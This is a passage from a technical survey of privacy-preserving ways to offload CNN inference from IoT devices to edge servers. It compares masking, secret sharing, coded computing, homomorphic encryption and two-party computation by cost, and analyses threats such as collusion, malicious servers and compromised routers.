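VeriSplit doesn't offload CNNs this way, but its vision transformers have pairs of dense layers separated only by an activation, so the same attack should recover the first layer of each pair. The camera therefore has to mask the inputs as well, and this combination forces VeriSplit to use small masks.

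### Splitting the picture between two servers

*A Lightweight Privacy-Preserving CNN Feature Extraction Framework for Mobile Sensing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses additive secret sharing to move the whole CNN off the device. For each pixel x, the phone draws a random number r, then sends r to one edge server and x − r to the other. The model is public, so both servers have the weights. Each server runs the linear layer on its own share, and only one adds the bias, so the two results add up to the layer's output for x.

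In this version of masked offloading, the phone sends the mask r to a second machine, which computes f(r) when the picture arrives. The phone therefore stores nothing and can't run out of masks.

The servers keep their shares, run the activation together and continue to the next layer, so the phone adds up only the final shares instead of collecting f(x) after each layer. The phone sends four bytes per pixel value to each server, which would total about 1.2 MB for an AlexNet input, compared with the 20.49 MB that LEP-CNN exchanges.

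### Multiplying and comparing shared numbers

To run an activation layer, the servers must be able to multiply two shared numbers, u and v. Neither server can do this alone, because each share of u has to meet both shares of v. Huang and colleagues use a standard tool called a Beaver triple. A trusted third party picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and gives each server a share of all three. The servers then tell each other enough to work out α = u − a and β = v − b, which reveal nothing because a and b act as masks. Since u = a + α and v = b + β,

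uv = c + αb + βa + αβ.

Each server knows α and β and holds shares of a, b and c, so it can compute a share of the product. If u = 9, v = 2, a = 20 and b = 5, then α = −11, β = −3 and c = 100, and the formula gives 100 − 55 − 60 + 33 = 18. A triple, like a mask, can be used only once.

ReLU requires the sign of a shared number u. The servers find it as follows:

1. The third party picks a random number r in advance and gives the servers shares of r and of each of its binary digits.
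2. The servers reveal v = u − r to each other. The mask r hides u.
3. They add v and r in binary, digit by digit with carries, without revealing the digits of r. Each carry requires multiplications of shared bits, for which they use triples.
4. The top digit of the sum is the sign of u. If u is negative, both servers replace their shares with zero. Otherwise they keep them.

Max-pooling works the same way, because comparing two numbers amounts to finding the sign of their difference.

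Huang and colleagues ran this on two quad-core servers in a local network, with one network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a deeper one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Accuracy matched that of the unprotected networks, at 99.14% and 82.45%. The online times for one image, in milliseconds, were:

| Layers | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.01 | 17.49 |
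| ReLU | 78.71 | 1,541.44 |
| Pooling | 121.58 (maximum) | 1.85 (average) |
| Fully-connected | 0.34 | 0.29 |

ReLU, usually one of the fastest steps, takes up 99% of the online time for the CIFAR-10 network. Each comparison of 32-bit numbers takes 33 rounds of messages and 316 bits, although the servers can process a whole layer at once. At 316 bits each, AlexNet's 658,272 ReLUs would require about 26 MB of traffic between the servers. The phone had far less to do and took 15 milliseconds to split one CIFAR-10 image.

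The scheme also leaks information to servers that don't collude, because in step 4 both servers learn the sign of every number that enters a ReLU. The weights are public, so an operator can learn from each sign whether a known weighted sum of pixels is positive. AlexNet's first layer would give 290,400 such facts about 154,587 pixel values. An operator could train a decoder on these sign patterns, as attackers do with feature maps. The proof by Huang and colleagues covers the messages inside each comparison but not the leak from the revealed results. A simulator that hasn't seen the picture couldn't produce the right signs, so the scheme fails the standard definition of privacy even without collusion. The servers could avoid this by keeping the sign in shared form and multiplying it by u with another triple, but they would have to exchange more messages.

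### Sharing the model as well

Triples also make it possible to hide the weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) describes an early system of this kind, SecureML, which splits both the model and the client's query between two servers. SecureML uses garbled circuits for comparisons, where one party encrypts a whole logic circuit and the other evaluates it. It handles only simple networks without convolutions.

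Wang, He and colleagues, in *PCNNCEC*, apply the idea to CNNs in industrial sensors. The cloud owns the model and splits it between two edge servers, and the client splits its data between the same two. The scheme replaces garbled circuits with a comparison protocol based on additive sharing, and the paper reports a better trade-off between delay and throughput than with garbled circuits or other sharing-based protocols. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Network Inference Framework With Edge Computing*, use two servers to analyse readings from wearable health sensors. The servers exchange no messages during convolution, and a simpler comparison protocol reduces traffic for the non-linear layers. They tested the scheme on two standard datasets and report faster computation than earlier schemes.

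Someone still has to supply the triples. For a whole layer, a triple can consist of a random matrix A, a random list r and their product Ar, because

Wx = Ar + (W − A)r + A(x − r) + (W − A)(x − r).

Computing Ar takes as much work as running the layer once, and every picture needs a new r. Wang and colleagues give this job to the cloud, so the edge servers don't have to make triples themselves and no other trusted party is needed. But the cloud then knows r and the edge servers see x − r, so the cloud and either edge server could together recover the picture. The scheme therefore requires three operators not to collude, although only two run the CNN.

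### More devices and a chosen threshold

Coded computing extends secret sharing to N devices, any T of which can pool their data without learning anything. If only the picture is secret, Adi Shamir's 1979 method is enough. For T = 1, the IoT device hides a number x in a line, s(z) = x + rz, where r is random. Device 1 gets s(1), device 2 gets s(2), and so on. One device can't determine x from its single point, but any two devices can by combining theirs.

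A linear layer turns this line into another line, Wx + zWr, so any two answers reveal Wx. Modulo 97, with x = 9 and r = 40, the first three devices receive 49, 89 and 32. If the weight is 2, they return 1, 81 and 64. The first two answers give 2 × 1 − 81 = −79, which is 18 modulo 97, the correct value of Wx. The third answer isn't needed, so that device can be slow or out of range. For a larger T, the IoT device uses a polynomial of degree T with T random coefficients, and needs T + 1 answers.

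*Privacy-Preserving Coded Mobile Edge Computing for Low-Latency Distributed Inference* (Schlegel, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies this to edge servers. Its example is a shopping centre app that multiplies a customer's private preferences by a public matrix to predict which products the customer would like. In the paper's model of delays with nine edge servers, the scheme hid the data from any single server and took 8% less time than an earlier scheme without privacy. It was faster because it replaced the earlier scheme's long error-correcting code, which was slow to decode. Hiding the data from larger groups of servers takes longer.

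Giving several shares to the same server to speed up the download weakens the protection. If a scheme resists four pooled shares and every server holds two, it resists only two colluding servers.

The app needs only one linear layer. For a CNN, the IoT device would have to decode the result after each layer, apply ReLU and share the output again. It would make as many round trips as in LEP-CNN and send at least T + 1 times as much data, but would not have to prepare or store unmasking terms.

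Hiding both factors of a product takes more devices. D'Oliveira, El Rouayheb and Karpuk (2018), in *GASP Codes for Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication*, study a user who wants the product of two secret matrices, A and B. Without splitting either matrix into blocks, the user picks random matrices R₁ to R_T and S₁ to S_T and forms

f(z) = A + R₁z + … + R_T zᵀ and g(z) = B + S₁z + … + S_T zᵀ.

Device n receives f(n) and g(n) and returns their product. These products are values of the polynomial h(z) = f(z)g(z), which has constant term AB and degree 2T, so the user needs 2T + 1 devices to determine h.

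For T = 1, this takes three devices. For example, 9 and 2 can be multiplied using f(z) = 9 + 4z and g(z) = 2 + 3z, with the modulus left out for simplicity. The devices, at z = 1, 2 and 3, return 13 × 5 = 65, 17 × 8 = 136 and 21 × 11 = 231. The product h(z) = f(z)g(z) has degree two, so h(0) = 3h(1) − 3h(2) + h(3) = 195 − 408 + 231 = 18. No device needs a triple or has to communicate with another.

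In this version every device does as much work as the original product. The user can reduce this by cutting the matrices into blocks. D'Oliveira and colleagues give an example in which A and B are each cut into three blocks and T is 2. They choose the powers of z so that each of the nine block products they want has its own power, while many of the unwanted terms share powers. This takes 18 devices, compared with 19 and 25 in two earlier schemes. Each device does a ninth of the work of the original product, so together they do twice that work. Without blocks, five devices would together do five times the work. Coded computing is therefore most efficient with many small devices, which makes it harder to find enough independent owners.

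Extra devices can also correct wrong answers. *Lagrange Coded Computing* (2018), which covers polynomial functions in general, shows that compensating takes one extra device for each missing answer and two for each false answer. If the IoT device can identify false answers with Freivalds' check, it can treat them as missing and needs only one extra device for each.

### Who could collude, and what they would learn

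Operators who pool their records can undo all these schemes with simple arithmetic:

| Scheme | Who would have to pool data | What they recover |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSplit's model masking | Both workers | The weights, but not the picture if the camera masks it too |
| Two servers with a public model (Huang and colleagues) | Both servers, or one server and the maker of the triples | Every ReLU input, and usually the picture |
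| Two servers with a shared model (Wang and colleagues) | Both edge servers | The picture and the model |
| | The cloud and one edge server | The picture |
| Shamir sharing | Any T + 1 devices | The picture |
| Polynomial code for one product | Any T + 1 devices | Both matrices |

Edge devices don't have to collude during the inference itself. A company that buys a rival operator, or an attacker who breaks into both companies' systems, could combine their stored records years later. The IoT device would detect nothing unusual, because every answer is still correct. *SERENE* (2024) can detect edge servers that agree on a false result by sending them tasks with known answers and looking for matching errors, but this doesn't work against servers that only exchange private data.

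One worker might also intercept the other's data without colluding. VeriSplit's workers share a home network, so a console that intercepted what the camera sent to the PC would have both halves of the model. The camera therefore has to encrypt its connection to each worker separately.

The usual argument for non-collusion is commercial rivalry. Huang and colleagues suggest running the two servers on competing services from Amazon and Microsoft. *MORSE* (2024), a secret sharing scheme for cloud servers, argues that a provider who gave its shares to a rival would also give it evidence of a data leak, which the rival could use to take legal action and win over the provider's customers. This gives each provider a good reason not to leak first, but less reason to refuse a swap, because each would then have evidence against the other and neither would want an investigation.

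*Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) uses two non-colluding servers. It calls this requirement "perhaps unrealistic in many domains" but reasonable in its own setting, where competitors such as Google and Symantec already provide the service. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for private document search, cites a Microsoft statement that collusion may be illegal, too costly or physically impossible, and that attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate. It also gives a real example, the messaging app Signal, which relies on secure hardware from different manufacturers so that users don't have to trust any single one.

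These arguments apply better to large cloud companies than to nearby machines. The only machines near a drone may be two base stations run by the same phone company, and the drone can't easily tell who owns them. A higher threshold doesn't necessarily help, because T is a number of machines, and one owner may have more than T. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which evaluates decision trees on two servers, argues that collusion is less of a practical risk if the servers never have to communicate. VeriSplit's workers and the devices in the Shamir-based scheme don't have to communicate, but the servers in Huang and colleagues' scheme exchange messages for every ReLU, so each can already identify and contact the other.

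Another option is to let the user own one of the machines. *P²RAG* gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company whose wallet service divides trust between its own server and the user's device. Zhang and colleagues suggest the user's own PC as one of VeriSplit's two workers. The user has no reason to help a rival manufacturer copy the camera's model. But the second worker is meant to protect the model, and a user who wanted the weights might control both the PC and the console. For hiding pictures, a trusted PC with enough computing power makes the second machine unnecessary, since the camera can send it the unmasked picture.

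Yang and colleagues call non-colluding servers "unrealistic and burdensome" and use the client as the second party. The client stores one share of the model, about 100 MB for ResNet-50, and the server stores the other. The client has no reason to help the server see its picture. However, the client has to take part in every layer again, which brings back the round trips. The model's owner still depends on the client and the server not colluding. A cloud operator who signed up as an ordinary customer would receive the client's share and could combine it with the server's to recover the whole model.

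## What the protection costs in time, traffic and energy

Published speedups for masked offloading range from about 1.4 to 87 times. All are relative to running the model on the device, and some of those local runs were surprisingly slow. It is just as useful to compare masking with sending the picture unprotected, and with cryptographic methods that also hide the model.

### Where LEP-CNN's 3.5 seconds go

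Tian and colleagues' 2019 prototype used a first-generation Raspberry Pi as the IoT device, a MacBook Pro as the edge device, and a 10 MB-per-second WiFi link. Running AlexNet took 124.99 seconds on the Pi alone and 3.508 seconds with the laptop's help, a 35.63-fold speedup. With the check for wrong answers switched on, the speedup was 30-fold. Accuracy stayed the same.

| Step | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
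| Sending masked data in both directions | 2.049 s | 58% |
| Activation and pooling layers on the Pi | 1.137 s | 32% |
| Masking and unmasking on the Pi | 0.216 s | 6% |
| Linear layers on the laptop | 0.106 s | 3% |

A faster edge device would hardly help. Even if the laptop took no time, the speedup would only rise from 35.6 to 36.7 times. The activation and pooling layers make up just 0.08% of AlexNet's operations, but because the Pi has to run them itself, the speedup could not exceed 110 times even if masking and sending took no time.

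For every layer, the reported sending time equals the data size divided by 10 MB per second. The times may therefore have been calculated rather than measured, and they leave out the short delay that each message adds. At 5 milliseconds per exchange, this delay would total 0.04 seconds for AlexNet's eight exchanges and 0.25 seconds for a network with 50 linear layers.

Most of the traffic comes from LEP-CNN's number format, which uses 20 bytes for each of the 1,074,307 numbers that the Pi and the laptop exchange per image. With four bytes per number, the total would fall from 20.49 MB to about 4.1 MB and the sending time to 0.41 seconds. AlexNet would then run in about 1.87 seconds, 67 times as fast as on the Pi alone, and the activation and pooling layers would take up most of that time.

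The gain also varies between layers. Offloading made the first convolution 11 times as fast and the fourth 94 times as fast. The first accounts for 41% of the traffic but 9% of the operations, so on a somewhat faster device it could make sense to run the first one locally and offload the later ones.

### Masked and unmasked offloading

If the owner trusted the laptop, the Pi could send it the picture and let it run the whole network. At one byte per number, an AlexNet input is 0.15 MB, which the link carries in about 0.015 seconds. The laptop then takes 0.106 seconds for the linear layers and very little for the rest. The total is about 0.12 seconds, roughly a thousand times as fast as the Pi alone.

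The privacy protection makes offloading about 29 times slower and multiplies the traffic by 139. With four-byte numbers, offloading would still be about 15 times slower. The gap in traffic is wider in practice, because a camera can compress an ordinary photograph before sending it, while properly masked data looks random and doesn't compress.

The 3.508 seconds also leave out the 0.114 seconds that the owner's laptop spends preparing each set of masks.

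### Energy

Tian and colleagues measured the Pi's power consumption with a USB meter. Running AlexNet locally with the network connection off, the Pi drew 0.81 watts and used 101.19 joules per image. With masked offloading, it drew 1.17 watts while computing and 1.42 watts while communicating, and used 4.49 joules per image, 95.56% less. Communication accounted for 2.90 of the 4.49 joules, so sending shorter numbers would reduce energy use as well as time.

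Offloading saves energy only while the device is processing an image. An idle Pi with its network connection on drew 0.78 watts, almost as much as a disconnected Pi running AlexNet. For the security camera that analyses five images every ten minutes, offloading uses about 22 joules and waiting for the next alarm uses 454. A disconnected Pi running AlexNet non-stop for ten minutes would use 486 joules, so the camera would save only about 2%. Offloading is still faster, since the Pi alone needs slightly more than ten minutes to process five images. To save much energy, a battery-powered device would have to switch off its radio between requests.

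### Why the published speedups can't be ranked

| Scheme | Small device | Network | Local | Offloaded | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEP-CNN | Raspberry Pi, one 700 MHz core | AlexNet | 125 s | 3.51 s | 35.6 times |
| The 2022 constant-storage scheme | Raspberry Pi 4, four 1.5 GHz cores | AlexNet | About 96 s | 6.76 s | 14.3 times |
| VeriSplit | Raspberry Pi 4 limited to 1 GB of memory | Large vision transformer | 82 s | About 14 to 42 s | 2 to 6 times |
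| Lu and colleagues | PC with a Core i7 processor | ResNet-50 | 626 s | 7.1 s | 87 times |

The schemes ran different networks on different hardware, but the local running times are a larger problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Raspberry Pi 4 ran VGG16 in 1.75 seconds. VGG16 takes about 31 billion operations, nearly 14 times as many as AlexNet, so at the same rate a Pi 4 would finish AlexNet in about 0.13 seconds. Tests of the 2022 scheme used the same model of Pi, but the reported speedup implies that AlexNet took 96 seconds locally. The program must have used the processor very inefficiently. With better software, running AlexNet locally would probably have been much faster than offloading it.

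The comparison between the 2022 scheme and one-time masks is more reliable because the designers ran both on the same equipment. Inference took 2.51 seconds with one-time masks and 6.76 seconds with the reusable pool, so keeping storage constant made inference take 2.7 times as long.

Lu and colleagues report speedups of 26 to 87 times, but these too are measured against slow local runs. VGG-16 took 95.3 seconds on their Core i7, a far more powerful processor than the Pi 4's. Even with a data-centre graphics card doing the heavy computation, their scheme took 2.57 seconds, longer than the Pi 4 needed by itself. Their totals also leave out the time spent sending data, an important omission because the client unrolls each input before sending it. For AlexNet's first layer, that would mean sending seven times as many numbers.

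VeriSplit reports that offloading cut delay by 28% to 83%, a speedup of 1.4 to 6 times. These results are for vision transformers, not CNNs, and the range covers different networks, device settings and levels of protection. The local run took 82 seconds, largely because the model didn't fit into 1 GB of memory. It was much faster with 2 GB. Offloading was up to 1.89 times slower over WiFi than over Ethernet, but still faster than the local run.

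VeriSplit's device can also prepare its own masks, which took 14.5 seconds per image on one core. With 26 seconds for inference and 17 for checking, the total is 57 seconds, still less than the local run. The device can do the preparation and checking when it is idle, but both still drain the battery if it runs on one.

### Homomorphic encryption

The Pi ran AlexNet's first convolution in 10 seconds without encryption, while CryptoNets needed 626 seconds, so encrypted offloading was much slower than not offloading.

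The best current results are far better, but mostly for small networks. A common test is to classify 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-20. *FHEON* (2025) took 403 seconds and 20.4 GB of memory to classify one encrypted image on an ordinary processor. *NPUFHE* (2026) took 9.87 seconds with an Ascend neural processor, compared with 810.70 seconds on its CPU. Accuracy was 92.21%, down from 92.41% without encryption.

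ResNet-20 takes about 82 million operations, less than 4% of AlexNet's total. Even the first-generation Pi, at the speed it reached on AlexNet, would finish ResNet-20 in about 4.5 seconds, less than half the time the neural processor needs with encryption.

Much of the delay comes from noise, the small error that each operation on encrypted data adds. If the errors build up too far, the client can't decrypt the result. The server can remove them with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which *NPUFHE* has to run 19 times per picture. Or the client can decrypt the intermediate data and encrypt it again. In *A Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Network Inference Framework for AIoT Applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a CNN of only a few layers, this re-encryption took about 22 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 11 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, while the encrypted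 convolutions took 31 seconds on a PC.

Processing pictures in batches reduces the average time per picture but doesn't shorten the wait for results. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), ResNet-20 averaged 8.86 seconds per picture in batches of 512, but each batch took about 76 minutes. The security camera would need 17 hours to collect enough pictures to fill one batch.

Encrypting only the sensitive part of a picture also saves time. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) did this for a region of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduced the time for the VGG-11 CNN from 4,517.7 to 251.1 seconds. The server receives everything outside the region unencrypted, so the device must first locate the sensitive part.

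Full-size photographs are still demanding to process. *FEnc²* (2026) ran ResNet-18 and MobileNet on encrypted ImageNet pictures with a single graphics card, and describes this as one of the largest complete computations under homomorphic encryption so far.

### Two-party computation

In two-party protocols, the client and server process secret-shared data together, so they can handle larger networks. The 2022 paper cites CrypTFlow2, the first such system to work at ImageNet scale, which needed over 600 seconds and 370 GB of traffic for ResNet-50 in one of its two versions. On the two networks compared, the 2022 scheme was 4.7 to 24.7 times as fast as CrypTFlow2 and sent 65 to 4,000 times less data.

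Prins and Mann (2024), in *Secure Neural Network Inference for Edge Intelligence*, tested CrypTFlow2's other version, which sends less data, and a newer system called Cheetah. Both the client and the server were eight-core Xeon machines with 64 GB of memory, connected at 941 megabits per second:

| Network | System | Time | Client energy | Server energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | CrypTFlow2 | 79.9 s | 797 J | 2,027 J |
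| SqueezeNet | Cheetah | 25.5 s | 772 J | 726 J |
| ResNet-50 | CrypTFlow2 | 371 s | 3,276 J | 16,741 J |
| ResNet-50 | Cheetah | 107.9 s | 2,758 J | 4,570 J |

The energy figures exclude what the machines use when idle. For ResNet-50, Cheetah's client used 27 times as much energy as the first-generation Pi did to run AlexNet by itself, although ResNet-50 takes only about 3.4 times as many operations. CrypTFlow2's client used slightly more energy than Cheetah's but over a longer time, so its average power was 8.8 watts instead of 25.5. Prins and Mann suggest that CrypTFlow2 could therefore be the better choice for a device that can't draw much power at once.

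They also slowed the link in steps to 3.89 megabits per second, which made inference much slower. They didn't try CrypTFlow2 at the lowest speed because it was clearly impractical. At that speed, LEP-CNN would take about 44 seconds to exchange AlexNet's masked data, so it would still be nearly three times as fast as the first-generation Pi alone.

*Jaguar* (2026) is 3.72 times as fast as Cheetah for ResNet-50 on a local network, and *OptiPrime* (2026) is 2.04 to 6.69 times as fast as Cheetah at link speeds from 10 MB to 1 GB per second. Dividing Prins and Mann's time for Cheetah by these ratios gives about 16 to 53 seconds, but this is only a rough guide because the test machines differed.

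Traffic is the bigger obstacle for an IoT device. *Jaguar* exchanges 962 MiB for one ResNet-50 image, which would take about 100 seconds at LEP-CNN's link speed. Masked offloading of ResNet-50 would involve about 19 million numbers, or 76 MB at four bytes each, which the same link could carry in under eight seconds. (With LEP-CNN's 20-byte format, a 32 GB card would hold masks for only about 80 such images, not the 250 that the 2022 paper estimates.)

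Masking also avoids the most difficult step in these protocols, comparing secret numbers for ReLU and max-pooling. *SecONNds* (2025) timed Cheetah and CrypTFlow2 running SqueezeNet on a single processor thread. Cheetah spent around 60 seconds on comparisons and 17 on convolutions, while CrypTFlow2 spent 140 and 70.

### What the extra time buys

Unlike LEP-CNN, the cryptographic methods suit a company that sells predictions from a private model. With fully homomorphic encryption or two-party computation, the server can keep its weights secret and the client its picture. The client learns only the final output, though in Cheetah and CrypTFlow2 it also knows the network's structure.

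A client that already has the model has little reason to use two-party computation to save work, because the protocol requires more computation from the client than running the network locally. It is useful mainly to a client that isn't allowed to have the model.

SAFHIRE, the system in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), divides the work as LEP-CNN does. The server runs the linear layers on encrypted data, and the client decrypts each result and applies the activation function. This avoids bootstrapping and needs no stored masks, but it requires one exchange per linear layer, and each typically takes seconds.

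A client that could see each layer's output could recover the model's exact weights by choosing its inputs carefully. SAFHIRE's server therefore shuffles the outputs into a secret order that changes with every exchange, and reverses the shuffle when the data comes back. ReLU applies the same function to each number, so the order doesn't affect it. None of these methods stops a client from training an imitation of the model on its final answers.

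### When masked offloading still pays

A simple calculation shows when masking can save time. Suppose a network's linear layers take O operations, and offloading them means exchanging V numbers of w bytes each. A device that performs s operations per second needs O/s seconds to run the layers itself. A link that carries b bytes per second needs Vw/b seconds for the masked data. Offloading can only be faster if

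b > s × w × V/O.

The formula omits the activation and pooling layers because the device runs them either way. It also leaves out masking, message delays and the edge device's computing time, so the real requirement is somewhat higher.

The first-generation Pi managed only about 18 million operations per second. Even with 20-byte numbers, it would need a link of just 0.17 MB per second to break even on AlexNet. The Pi 4 in Zhang and colleagues' VGG16 test managed nearly 18 billion operations per second, about a thousand times as many. With four-byte numbers and that speed, the requirements are:

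| Network | Operations | Numbers exchanged | Operations per number | Minimum link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.27 billion | 1.07 million | 2,110 | 34 MB/s |
| VGG16 | 31 billion | 22.7 million | 1,360 | 52 MB/s |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 billion | 19 million | 400 | 180 MB/s |
| MobileNet | 1.1 billion | 10.5 million | 110 | 650 MB/s |

These estimates assume that the Pi 4 runs every network as efficiently as VGG16. The WiFi in the 2022 tests could carry at most 37.5 MB per second, barely enough for AlexNet. Gigabit Ethernet carries up to 125 MB per second, which is enough for AlexNet and VGG16 but not for the other two. These limits are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave VGG16 unmasked because of the traffic.

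Networks designed to need less computation benefit least from masking. MobileNet needs half as many operations as AlexNet but exchanges almost ten times as many numbers.

Neural accelerators shift the balance further towards local execution. For a device performing a trillion operations per second, offloading AlexNet would need a link of about 1.9 GB per second to be as fast as running it locally. Accelerators like the one Zhang and colleagues ruled out require models with short integer weights, but the loss of accuracy can be small. In *OptiPrime*'s tests, converting both weights and activations to 8 bits reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.14% to 75.93%. The conversion also cuts weight storage to a quarter of what single precision needs.

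Masked offloading is therefore useful for CNNs only in fairly narrow conditions. The device must be slow and lack an accelerator, but have gigabytes of storage for masks and a good connection to the edge device. The CNN must do a lot of computation for each number exchanged, as AlexNet and VGG16 do. Too little memory can also justify offloading, as in VeriSplit's tests with the vision transformer, but compressing the model or adding a gigabyte of memory may solve that problem without sending anything to an untrusted machine.

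## Where the threat model is disputed

LEP-CNN assumes that the edge device follows the protocol, that nobody tampers with the camera, and that the owner is willing to give the model to every edge device. Recent security incidents cast doubt on all three assumptions. But masks can keep the image secret even if the edge device breaks the protocol.

### Why false answers don't unmask the picture

This argument doesn't appear in the papers, but it follows from the masking equations. The edge device receives c = x + r and should return Wc. Any false answer can be written as Wc + e, and the operator knows e because they know both W and c. When the IoT device subtracts Wr, it gets Wx + e, the true output plus that error.

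The device then applies the activation function to this wrong output and adds a fresh mask before sending it again. The error changes the next layer's input, but the operator sees only the masked version.

In the example modulo 97, the edge device should return 32, 87, 65 and 71 for the layer with a bias. If it adds 20 to the second number, it returns 10 instead of 87. The IoT device then unmasks this to 19, when the correct value is −1. ReLU leaves 19 unchanged, but would have turned −1 into 0. The next mask in this position is 95, so the IoT device sends 19 + 95 = 114, which is 17 modulo 97. With a correct answer it would have sent 95. But the operator can't infer the unmasked value from the 17, because it could equally be 0 with a mask of 17.

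The same is true for a whole image, even if the operator chooses each error after studying all the earlier messages. For a given picture and a given way of choosing errors, exactly one set of masks produces any given eight arrays c₁ to c₈. The first array determines the first error, which determines the second layer's input x₂, so only the mask r₂ = c₂ − x₂ produces c₂, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The eight arrays therefore have probability 1/p^415,035 for every picture, the same as with an honest edge device.

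This agrees with Slalom's privacy guarantee, which Tramèr and Boneh prove for any efficient server, including one that returns false answers. In their proof, they don't discuss how a false answer affects later inputs, or what the server learns if the trusted side stops partway through.

Stopping after a failed check could in principle leak information about the input. In Slalom, the trusted side stops when Freivalds' check fails, which happens when Σ sᵢeᵢ isn't zero, where the sᵢ are secret numbers and the eᵢ are the errors in the server's output. This condition doesn't depend on the image, so the server can learn something only about the secret numbers. Sampling in LEP-CNN is equally safe, because the result of the check depends on which outputs are wrong and which ones the device tests.

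Rejecting answers that unmask to implausibly large numbers would be riskier. If the device rejects every output above some limit B, the operator can add B − t to a correct answer and see whether the device stops. If it does, the true output was greater than t.

The argument is exact only for uniform masks modulo p. With VeriSplit's floating-point masks, an operator could add a large number to every output so that ReLU no longer sets any of them to zero. The inputs to the next layer would then vary more than the owner allowed for, and the masks would leak more.

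### What an alarm can give away

Slalom's definition covers what the server sees during the protocol, but not what the client does with the result. If a camera sounds an alarm whenever "dog" has the highest score, a server operator who hears the alarm learns that result without deviating from the protocol.

Cheating lets the operator choose what the alarm reveals. They can add the same very large number to the scores for "dog" and "wolf", so that no other class can win. The alarm then shows whether "dog" scored higher than "wolf". Adding a small extra amount to one of the two scores shows whether the difference between them exceeds that amount. If the scene stays still, each new picture can halve the range in which the difference could lie, so ten pictures can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

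An operator who also falsifies the earlier layers might be able to learn about one part of the picture. If they subtract a large number from every output of AlexNet's first layer except one, ReLU sets the others to zero. The rest of the network then depends on that single output, which is a known weighted sum of 363 pixel values. With the right errors in later layers, the alarm could in principle sound only when this sum exceeds a chosen threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this, and rounding could make it difficult.

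The attack reveals only one bit per picture. An uncompressed AlexNet input has about 1.2 million bits, so a camera that sends 720 pictures a day would take more than four years to leak one complete picture, even if nothing in front of it moved. The attack is better suited to answering a narrow question, such as whether a particular window is lit.

Running Freivalds' check on every layer would stop these attacks, because the camera would reject the false answer before acting on it. An integrity check therefore also protects privacy when other people can see or hear what the camera does. LEP-CNN's sampling would probably miss the altered scores.

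### Hijacked routers and TV boxes

The energy supplier that Paverd and colleagues describe has to consider regulators, auditors and its own reputation. The company that owns an edge device may face the same pressures, but someone else may be controlling the device.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) described a backdoor that the manufacturer Videostrong had built into Android TV boxes for profit. It affected more than 1.3 million boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The malware let strangers rent the owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that it could also silently install apps, run commands with system privileges and capture the screen.

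A few months earlier, the FBI had seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a service that rents out home internet connections. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) links NetNut to at least two million compromised devices and says the service distributed software for smart TVs and streaming boxes. NetNut's operator was a publicly traded company, so the risk of losing its reputation doesn't always keep a business honest.

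Attackers also target routers, an obvious place to put an edge device. In July 2026, security agencies from 12 countries warned that Russian state-backed hackers were breaking into routers with weak credentials for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment (Maundrill, 2026, *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide*). The hackers were after business and critical infrastructure networks, according to *Russian hackers exploiting vulnerable internet routers, NSA warns* (Betz, 2026). In August, Jones (2026) reported on a separate group called Fire Ant in *State-linked actor targets Cisco routers for espionage*. The group used Cisco routers to collect data on trusted networks, according to TechRadar's *Cisco routers are being turned into surveillance vantage points*.

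None of these attackers are known to have targeted offloaded neural networks, so the evidence is indirect. It shows that outsiders take over large numbers of these devices, but not that they would falsify a CNN's results. A spy has a good reason to return correct results, because a router that works properly attracts no attention. "Curious-but-honest" describes such a spy quite well, and masks are a good defence.

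The incidents weaken the case for leaving the integrity check off. Tian and colleagues let users decide whether to turn it on, based on the setting and how trustworthy the edge devices are. But a user can't judge a router's trustworthiness if neither they nor its owner knows that someone has broken into it.

### What a thief gets from the camera

Masks don't protect against malware on the camera, because the malware can read the picture before the camera masks it. Such malware can be hard to avoid. According to IntelFusions, the backdoor in the XCPE case passed Google's certification tests because it loaded its malicious code only after the first boot, and it reinstalled itself if the owner removed it. Krebs on Security reports that the takedown probably also cut off access to more than 10 million other compromised systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines.

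Tian and colleagues reply that protecting the IoT device is a separate research problem. This is partly fair, because no offloading scheme can hide a picture from someone who controls the camera. But a stolen memory card full of masks also endangers pictures the camera took before the theft or takes after it.

If a thief copies the card and puts it back, deleting used masks doesn't protect later pictures, because the copy includes the masks for those pictures.

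If the camera deletes each mask r and its unmasking term f(r) after use, someone who has recorded months of traffic and then steals the camera can't unmask the earlier pictures. If the camera deleted only the masks, the thief could subtract f(r) from the edge device's recorded answer f(x + r) to get the real feature map f(x), then try to reconstruct the picture from it.

Deleting a file from a memory card isn't enough, because it usually only marks the space as free. The card's controller may also keep old copies elsewhere, since it spreads writes across the chip to reduce wear. A safer design would encrypt each set of masks with its own 16-byte key and keep the keys in a small memory that the camera can reliably overwrite. The keys for 1,600 images would need only about 26 KB.

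A camera that generates its masks from a seed, as Slalom's TEE does, needs a different precaution, because the seed can be used to reproduce all the old masks. After each picture, the camera could replace the seed with the seed's hash. A thief who finds the current seed can't feasibly reverse the hash to recover the earlier ones. The owner can compute the same sequence of seeds when preparing the unmasking terms.

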